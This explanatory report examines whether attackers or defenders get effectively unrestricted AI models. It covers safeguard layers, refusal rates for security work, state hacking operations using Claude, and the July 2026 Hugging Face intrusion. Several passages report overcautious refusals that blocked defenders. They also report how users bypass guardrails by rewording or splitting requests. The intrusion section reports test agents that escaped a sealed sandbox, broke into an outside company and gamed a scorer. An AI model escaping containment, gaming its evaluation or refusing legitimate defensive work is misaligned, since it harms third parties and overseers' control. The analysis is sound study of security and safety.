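# Whether attackers or defenders get helpful-only AI models

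## What a helpful-only model is and where attack-risk tests use one

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, train the models to refuse some requests and add further checks. A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers mostly keep these versions to themselves and use them to test how much damage a model could help someone do. In cybersecurity, many professionals say that attackers in effect have helpful-only models because they get around the restrictions, while defenders follow the rules and put up with refusals. Others think that attackers mostly use the same products as everyone else, or that the developers and the security teams they have vetted have the least restricted models.

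An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. An intruder who has found a working exploit might ask a model to explain it so he can run it against a company. An incident responder, whose job is to find out how a break-in happened and close the hole, might find the same code on that company's server and ask the same question. Both need the same answer, so refusing the question leaves the responder without help, and answering it also helps the intruder. Often the only difference between the two requests is the purpose each user states, and anyone can lie about that. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security, describes two prompts that asked for identical actions, a search for credentials followed by the deletion of audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other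 because the stated intent differed. Experts who rated the request on its technical content alone saw little defensive value in it.

### Where the term comes from

The name comes from early research at Anthropic on training assistants. Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, Yuntao Bai and colleagues collected human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness as separate datasets, so they could train a model on the helpfulness judgements alone. They also found that the two aims conflicted, since a model trained heavily on harmlessness tended to evade questions.

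Developers have since used the term more loosely in their system cards, the reports on a model's tests that they publish at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels the version given to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, "bio-railfree (helpful-only)", which suggests that OpenAI had lifted the restrictions for biology and perhaps no others.

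### The layers of safeguards

Trained refusal is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. It stops people who ask plainly for something harmful, and it still works when a developer has switched off all the safeguards around the model. It is weaker against a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI tests trained refusal without the production filters. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because the prompts came from attacker models that were instructed to break earlier models.

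A classifier is a separate filter that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous, so it can catch a request that gets past the model's training. Anthropic runs its cyber filter in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the values it computes as it works. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to another language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. OpenAI can also pause an answer partway through while it runs a further check. A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists rerouting to less capable models among the company's measures.

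Classifiers also block harmless work by mistake. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic reported this in a footnote to its results, which the software blogger paddo (2026) highlighted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The two models have identical weights, so the filters caused the whole difference.

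Refusals and classifiers both work poorly against an attacker who breaks a job into harmless-looking pieces, as Irregular acknowledges in its proposal for judging requests one at a time. Account monitoring is meant to address this by following a user's behaviour over time. OpenAI lists repeated attempts to chain exploits together as one behaviour that can lead to closer monitoring, a stricter refusal setting, loss of the advanced cyber capabilities or a ban. But the user has already had some help by then, and a banned user can try to open another account.

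Identity checks determine who can use looser settings, as in the vetted access programmes that both companies run for security teams. The checks keep out anonymous users but do little to stop someone who takes over an approved person's account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

### Four conditions that pass under one name

The phrase "the model without guardrails" can mean any of four things. A helpful-only model in the strict sense was never trained to refuse. Developers usually test it in-house without a filter, and outsiders rarely get access unless they are contracted testers.

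A production model with its classifiers off is not a helpful-only model, because it still refuses requests it was trained to refuse. Mythos 5.1 is a lightly guarded production model, although Anthropic writes in one passage that it "has no safeguards". Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do, and the company used a separate helpful-only variant of it for a test of automated influence campaigns.

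A jailbroken production model still has all its layers of safeguards, but the user has found a way past some of them for some requests. The developer can still see the user's account, the jailbreak may soon stop working, and the answers may be worse than an unrestricted model's.

The remaining case is the stripped model, which is an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and alter) with its trained refusals removed. It runs on the user's own hardware or a rented machine, so the original developer can't apply a classifier or close an account. A stripped model is at most as capable as the open model it was made from, so a very high score for a closed model in a developer's laboratory is not evidence of what a stripped model can do.

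### Why tests run with safeguards reduced

Developers test for dangerous abilities partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a score measured with safeguards already in place would be of little use for that decision. Safeguards can also fail after release. Developers therefore want to know the most that misuse could achieve if refusals and filters did nothing. OpenAI describes how it estimates this maximal capability for cyberattacks in its technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which models under test broke into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. It runs ExploitGym without the production classifiers. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits.

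Refusals can distort a score enough to move a model from below an expert baseline to above it, depending on how the tester counts them. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical, unwritten knowledge that laboratory work needs, with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions). When OpenAI counted the model's 16 refusals as successes, the score rose to 90.00% (54 questions). SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the count, which on the same answers would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

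A helpful-only version keeps refusals from lowering a model's score, but it does not make the model more capable. On tasks that provoke few refusals, the two versions score about the same. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, and they scored 0.42 and 0.45 on predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells. The helpful-only score is an upper limit only in the sense that refusals no longer reduce it. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might raise them.

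Practice differs from one test to the next, even within one company.

| Model and test | Version tested | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, biology: helping a novice make a known threat | Model with trained refusals; refusals count as successes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology: designing something new | Helpful-only version, often beside the standard one | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology: SecureBio's capability tests | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, classifiers off | OpenAI |
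| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | The card does not specify | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, cybersecurity | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, influence campaigns | Helpful-only variant | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | No capability score | Anthropic |

Reporting was less consistent a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some developers that had tested a helpful-only version and others that reported no such tests.

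### What the score leaves out

The missing score for Fable 5.1 matters to anyone who uses these results to predict what defenders will get. In one of Anthropic's tests, which left out some of the Firefox 147 browser's defences, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. A security team with an ordinary Fable 5.1 account uses a model with the same weights but gets far weaker results. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, the requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks was nearly identical to the older model's. Anthropic had reported a similar gap between the previous pair of models. Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

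OpenAI reports that the same product, Astra, completed 2.4% of tasks asking for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92% with vetted access. Defenders use these exploits to check whether a flaw is real. A software maker that expected its outside researchers to match the laboratory score would plan for flaws to be found and patched much faster than most of those researchers could manage.

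Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model under two names, with Mythos open to organisations that apply. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, attributes the whole difference between the two to more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

The laboratory score doesn't measure what an intruder can get from the model either, because the test uses the model without restrictions. An intruder with an ordinary account meets the same classifiers as the security team. He may be more willing to lie, retry and lose accounts, but the score doesn't show how much that helps him.

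### A measure of effective access

Effective access is the help a user really obtains from a model once refusals, lost quality and bans are counted. For a task of n steps, a simple estimate that leaves bans aside is

E = C × pⁿ × q

Here C is the model's success rate on the task when it refuses nothing, which is roughly what the laboratory tests measure. p is the chance that the user gets an answer to any one step, after as many retries as they want. If all n steps need an answer, the chance of getting every one is pⁿ. q is the share of the model's usual quality that remains when the user disguises a request or splits it up, since doing so may make the answers worse.

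For a helpful-only model, p and q are both 1, so E equals C. Switching off the classifiers raises p, though trained refusals may keep it below 1. A jailbreak raises p and may lower q. A model stripped of its refusals has p close to 1, but C is now the success rate of a different model, and removing the refusals may have reduced quality. The fallback from Fable to Opus 4.8 lowers q, because the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

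Because of the exponent, refusals reduce the chance of success more on longer tasks. A user who gets nine steps in ten answered will complete a ten-step task only about 35% of the time, whereas a 10% loss of quality lowers the result by 10% however long the task is. OpenAI grades the severity of jailbreaks in a similar way. Testers first assess how much of what the model normally refuses becomes available under a jailbreak, and then how much ability the model loses.

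The formula treats the steps as independent, but they often are not. A jailbreak that works on the first step may well work on the rest, so the chance of finishing could be higher than pⁿ, and as high as p. It can also be lower than pⁿ, because OpenAI applies a stricter refusal setting to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, so early attempts can lower p for later ones. A ban would cut p to zero until the user found another account. A refused step does not always end the attempt, since a skilled user can do that part by hand or take it to another model. This is one reason the same safeguards may hold back a beginner more than an expert.

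## The view that attackers work without refusals while defenders do not

Security teams increasingly rely on AI models that run on someone else's servers. Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network equipment maker Cisco, argued in August 2026 that this dependence exposes them to a hidden "safety penalty", the friction that arises when safeguards built to protect the general public interfere with legitimate security work. For example, if a model's filters flag an analyst's request to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, the analyst has to do the job by hand. During a live break-in, that delay gives the intruder more time. Talos believes attackers don't face this friction.

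The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers can choose a model that does not refuse them.
2. Defenders depend on hosted models, which run behind a developer's safeguards and refuse some defensive work.
3. Refusals therefore cost defenders more than they cost attackers.

People who hold this view give different accounts of how attackers avoid refusals. Talos thinks they pick a permissive model. It names two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says they have far fewer restrictions than Western models behind commercial interfaces. Attackers can also strip out a model's safety training, but Talos expects that most won't need to. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, is less specific. It refers in one place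 to attackers with "unaligned tools", in another to attackers who retrain a model until it stops refusing, and in its conclusion to attackers who use jailbreaks.

An attacker who depends on jailbreaks can still be hindered by filters and bans, though perhaps less than an honest user who never tries to get around a refusal. Someone who runs an open-weight model comes much closer to the freedom Talos describes, but gives up the strongest closed models. Talos replies that those models have lost most of the lead in reasoning that used to make their guardrails worth tolerating.

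Attackers who could use a model without refusals may not choose one. Talos says that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after developers banned the groups. But its study of logs that hackers had accidentally exposed, which Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), found that the hackers mostly used closed models.

Talos attributes defenders' dependence on outside providers mainly to cost. A single security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) cannot afford the computing power, skilled staff and research needed to run a top-tier model in-house. Most security teams have therefore handed this part of their work to a handful of providers, whose rules they must accept.

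Even if refusals hinder defenders more than attackers, developers might still be right to keep them. An argument for dropping them would also have to show that they stop few attackers, or that the attacks they stop matter less than the defensive work they delay. Campbell doesn't argue for dropping refusals. In a plain-language summary of the Scale AI research, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), he says that work on preventing misuse has made real progress and asks for better guardrails.

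### Refusals in a student defence competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues provide the main measurement of how often models refuse defenders. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from the defending side, so they treated every refusal as a mistake. The study covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation was one prompt and one answer. An answer counted as a refusal if the model declined outright, declined with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, or gave only generic guidance without usable details.

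| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| **By model** | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| **By task** | |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| **By wording** | |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
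| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

The highest refusal rate was for system hardening, which is defensive by definition because it means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. There were no refusals for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks.

The offensive terms were eleven words that often come up in attacks, among them "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused prompts containing one of them 2.72 times as often as other prompts. The two groups contained different prompts, so differences between the tasks may account for part of the gap, although the researchers describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. A further test suggests that the words alone did not determine which prompts were refused. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where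 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of an offensive term or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused prompts that resembled harmful requests overall, as a defender's questions about an attack inevitably do.

Students who wrote that they were on the blue team (the defending side) or that the exercise was authorised got more refusals than students who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because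 a model may answer a prompt it refused earlier, and the paper does not describe a test in which the refused prompts were sent again unchanged.

Prompts with both an offensive term and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%. Going by the published percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained an offensive term and only about ten of those also claimed authorisation, so the 50% probably represents around five refusals.

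Campbell mentions that models seemed somewhat more likely to answer when the student described damage already under way. The effect disappeared when the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

### What the competition figures leave open

All three models date from 2024. Developers have since changed both how they train their models and the filters around them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models refuse security teams today.

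The refusal counts are also approximate. Software searched each answer for typical phrases such as "I'm unable to", and three of the authors then checked 200 answers by hand. The software had marked 50% of these as refusals, and the human readers marked 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that may not follow, because the sample probably contained far more marked answers than the roughly 12% in the full set. Given these figures and the reported agreement of 80%, about 35 of the 100 marked answers in the sample were not refusals, and about 5 of the 100 unmarked answers were. Because unmarked answers are much more common in the full set, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out there, leaving the overall rate near 12%. The comparisons between tasks and wordings could still shift.

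Some of the refusals may also have been justified. Llama refused one student who asked for a tool that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. The student wanted it to train a team for a competition, which is harmless, but an attacker could use the same tool, and many people would want a model to ask for more than the user's word. The study has no comparison set of requests that a model should refuse, so a model that complied with every request would have got a perfect score.

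The researchers didn't study attackers, which is the most important limitation for the argument. They collected no attackers' prompts and didn't test the tools attackers use, so Campbell's statement that attackers "face no equivalent constraints" is an assumption of the research. The paper also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the students. Its methods section describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, which would have tested this directly, but the results section doesn't report that comparison.

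### Evidence from newer models

In OpenAI's more recent comparison of standard and vetted access to GPT-6 Astra, the model completed hardly any requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access. Such requests are narrower and riskier than most of what the students asked for, so the comparison can't show whether refusals have become more common overall.

People in the industry describe similar trouble with everyday investigations. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports a laboratory exercise at ExtraHop, a threat-detection company, in which engineers asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of active exploitation. Most completed the same investigation when the engineers described the activity as unusual network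 behaviour and set out the investigation step by step. One major model refused every version. ExtraHop gave no counts, but its account agrees with the competition study that the wording of a defensive request can determine whether a model helps, and that models differ in what they refuse.

Vetted users also complain about refusals. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), researchers who have passed a developer's checks may send the same request on different days and get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained there that this matters to defenders because they can hardly tell, without trying to exploit a reported flaw, whether it is almost impossible to reach or exploitable only in a rare configuration. He said the attempt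 also shows how urgent the repair is and whether it works.

Some of these researchers have switched to open models on their own machines, partly because of refusals but also to keep their work confidential. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, said that his colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions. They search for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company's control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a leak would let criminals use it before a fix exists.

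Another complaint of this kind followed an October 2026 breach at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Intruders got into an old system, affecting 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's online console. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, writes that the response to the breach showed how companies without verified access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves. The article doesn't identify any request that a model refused, so it adds little evidence about how refusals affect defenders.

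A better test would compare how often models refuse legitimate requests with how often they refuse requests that they should refuse. Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic do this for biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 141 research prompts in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the framing stays the same while the biological risk rises from benign to borderline to dual-use, meaning useful for both research and harm. They added 15 prompts that a model should refuse. They conclude that a plain refusal rate ranks models in the wrong order, because a low rate may come from good judgement or from a failure to refuse anything. The same caution applies to the Scale AI ranking, in which Llama looks best because it refused least.

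*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), by cybersecurity researchers at Irregular, argues that models refuse harmless defensive work and also comply with malicious requests when the user hides the intent. This supports part of the asymmetry argument without relying on open models. A dishonest user can reword a request to look innocent, while an honest user asking about an exploit may simply use the word. Defenders can learn to rephrase too, as the ExtraHop engineers did, but this takes time, and an automated agent may not try it.

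### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known example of a defender blocked in an emergency comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers when the platform processed it. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The attacker was evidently an AI system, since it carried out thousands of actions through many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI model that separates real security alerts from noise.

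The staff then wanted AI agents to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruder used to give orders. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. TechTarget later identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and wrote that they "largely refused".

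Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later technical timeline that puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600 between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, to decipher most of the commands that the attacker had split up and encrypted.

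When Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. It supposed that the attacker had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. It reasoned that in both cases no usage policy had bound the attacker, while its own investigators had run into the safeguards of the models they tried first. The company concluded that defenders should choose a capable model they can run themselves, and test it, before an incident happens. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

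David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, soon used the case to make a stronger claim, that the guardrails had impaired defensive security. He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handled without trouble. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who said that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders needed the same capabilities. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them before. Neither man knew at the time who the attacker was.

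### OpenAI's disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been running the exploit-writing test ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model used only for internal research. Both models had reduced cyber refusals and, as usual for that test, ran without the production classifiers.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were supposed to work in a sealed environment without internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages and used it to get out. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test and broke in to get them. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours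 the agents worked out how to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it.

Hugging Face's two guesses about the attacker, a jailbroken hosted product or an open-weight model, were therefore both wrong. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also buy, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to get further into the system failed. Unlike the version sold to customers, that agent ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards.

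OpenAI also says that its production guardrails would have detected the activity. It gives three pieces of evidence:

- Its classifiers would have flagged the models' answers to the high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe.
- In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the research set-up.
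- An optional second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.

The classifier result is the most direct evidence of what a criminal could do with an ordinary account. The Codex instructions encourage a model to stay within its task, so they offer less protection when the user asks for a break-in than when the model attempts one unasked. The review of risky actions has a similar weakness, because in one of its modes it asks the user to confirm, and a criminal would agree. OpenAI also ran all these checks on its own safeguards after the event, using agents that had had no filter to get around, whereas an attacker who meets a filter can disguise the request or split it up.

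Software developer Simon Willison thought the disclosure made the asymmetry worse. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security. He found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not turn to OpenAI's models for help against an attack by one of them. But he was guessing that OpenAI's products were among those that had refused, and TechTarget names only Anthropic's. Claude Fable 5 also refused to proofread Willison's article about the incident and passed him to a less capable model.

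The incident shows that safeguards can hinder a defender in an emergency, since they got in the way of legitimate requests during a real break-in, when help was most useful. How much they slowed the response is less clear. Talos writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure gives no length for any delay and emphasizes how fast the analysis went once the open model was running. By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had begun to contain the intrusion and was reconstructing it with its own open models.

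The incident doesn't prove that criminals have a model like the one that broke in. The attacking agents belonged to a developer that had reduced the safeguards for a test, and the model that did most of the damage was never available to the public. OpenAI has since moved that model's weights to restricted storage. A criminal with a normal GPT-5.6 Sol account would have faced the classifiers that the test left out. A month after the disclosure, Talos correctly described the attack as a breakout during testing, then said "that asymmetry is already being exploited". But the incident is evidence only that defenders face refusals, not that attackers work without them.

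Attackers working without refusals are a greater worry for the future. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities. If an open model did, no developer could use classifiers to block criminals from misusing it.

### How far a defender can avoid the cost

Hugging Face recovered quickly because it already had the machines and staff to run a large open model. A defender in that position can send any refused request to the same kind of model that an attacker would use. It then has at least as much effective access as an attacker who has only the open model, and may have more, because it can still use a stronger hosted model for everything that model will answer. The defender still loses time switching models and gets lower-quality answers on the refused steps than the hosted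 model would have given.

Refusals hurt a team more if it has no fallback, especially if it relies on automated agents. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and then hardens the system. If refusals at the last two steps are independent, a hosted model would answer both only about 37% of the time at the refusal rates they measured. An open model that never refused would complete the job more often, even if it succeeded only 40% as often as the hosted model did when it answered. A person could rephrase a refused request or do that step by hand, but an agent might do neither. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave the system exposed while reporting that it had finished.

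For most security teams, then, the disadvantage depends on whether they can get a fallback ready in time. Talos compares four ways of doing so:

| Option | What the team gains | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on its own hardware | Full choice of model and safeguards | Months to obtain processors, high initial cost, scarce specialists |
| Rent dedicated capacity for a model it chooses | No hardware to maintain | Short supply; shared capacity can bring back the provider's filters |
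| Send only refused requests to a smaller model it controls | Keeps the hosted model for daily work at little initial cost | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret a request differently |
| Share a model across an industry | Members divide the cost and set the rules | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it in the same crisis |

Vetted access is another possible remedy. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the incident, so it is unknown whether earlier access would have prevented the refusals.

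Security companies have started to build fallbacks into their products. According to TechTarget, the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July 2026, proposes a design that keeps a security team's data and rules separate from the AI model, so that the team can replace a model that refuses. Using several models may also help a team find more flaws even when none of them refuses. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found in its own tests that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities and that the major models overlapped surprisingly little in what they found.

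These vendors and Cisco all have products to sell, but defenders would face the same difficulty even if they didn't. An attacker can download a model without asking anyone, while a hospital's security team may need a budget, approval for the supplier and someone who knows how to run the model, all before the break-in. Talos advises teams to start by recording how often their models refuse them, but it doesn't give a figure of its own.

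## The view that attackers mostly use ordinary production models

The malicious operations that AI developers have described in most detail ran on production models, the versions that ordinary customers use with the safeguards on, even though attackers could run an open model instead. Spies have rebuilt malware, criminals have sorted stolen data and propagandists have written fake news using the same Claude and ChatGPT products that companies give their staff. On this view, most attackers do meet refusals and lose accounts, but they accept both because the products are useful enough to justify the trouble.

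Developers see only their own services, so their reports can't show how many attackers use something else. Some outside evidence supports the view, since Talos found mostly closed models in chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. The developers' reports are better evidence of how much an attacker can do with a model that sometimes refuses.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from a larger group of such accounts because the records were detailed enough to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. An account banned after one or two requests would rarely have left that much detail, so the sample may overrepresent people who got a fair amount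 done before being banned.

Malware development was the most common use, at 560 accounts (67%). Almost as many accounts used Claude to disguise malicious files (64.7%), and more than half used it to collect data from compromised machines or to weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Most of these attackers therefore used Claude to write code before the break-in and used it less once inside.

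About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write files and run commands as well as answer questions. Professional software developers use the same product. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between people who used only the coding agent and those who used only the chat window or programming interface.

Guru and colleagues measured risk with a score from 0 to 100 that adds together three factors: what the actor appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the harm that followed or could have followed. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Someone who built working malware with Claude but had no known victim would then score zero, and Guru and colleagues added the factors so that such cases would still register. The score ranks cases by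 how much they should worry a defender, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account can score high without having harmed anyone. Neither the score nor the rest of the study shows how often Claude refused requests from the 832 accounts.

The share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Part of the rise may come from better detection, as the researchers acknowledge, and the score draws on Anthropic's own classifiers. But the requests also changed. Requests to list the user accounts inside a network, which usually come from someone who has already broken in, rose by 8.9%. Requests to automate the removal of data rose by 6.2%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%.

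The technical sophistication of an account's owner correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. If unskilled users could get this far, getting past Claude's refusals can't have required expertise.

These accounts probably faced lighter safeguards than a new customer would today. By June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had added filters that block prohibited cyber requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. The study is therefore good evidence about production models that relied more on trained refusals and account monitoring, but weaker evidence about what gets past the newer filters.

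### Two operations that ran on ordinary Claude models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology and weapons development. All but one used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's regular models. The exception, which involved Fable, was a case of illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic found no other misuse of Fable and none of Mythos, partly because Fable 5 came out only during 2026. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and new, so they are weak evidence of what a typical attacker does.

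The company tracks one of the groups as GTG-20006 and considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, along with makers of drones and drone parts. The group used Claude at every stage. Claude gathered information on targets, registered web domains and set up the servers for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. In some intrusions it ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks under the operators' direction. It then sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

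The most worrying part for defenders was that AI agents kept the group's malware hidden. The agents kept checking whether security products had begun to detect it and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Defenders normally gain time when they publish a way to detect a piece of malware, because the attacker has to write something new. Here the agents did most of that work, and people stepped in mainly to adjust their instructions. Anthropic's account of the case mentions no refusals, though there may have been some.

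A second group, GTG-10007, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security software and network equipment. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Claude took apart the devices' software, suggested where a flaw might lie, wrote exploit code and tested it on copies in the group's laboratory. The work continued around the clock, even when the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. In separate research on a major security product, the group confirmed several unknown flaws in its laboratory.

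CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes this operation to two Chinese undergraduates, but according to Anthropic they were among several operators. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they were not beginners, though few students could run a research programme like this without AI. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It broke into an education company and a retailer, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

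Developers test models' ability to write exploits with safeguards reduced, but GTG-10007 got working exploits from models that anyone could buy. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed or how many requests Claude refused, so readers can't compare the group's success rate with the rates in those tests.

### Why an attacker would choose a commercial product

One reason attackers use production models is quality. A Russian-speaking criminal in the September report targeted AI companies with the stated aim of accessing a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and a campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but neither got him access. He would have had little reason to try if a free open model had met his needs.

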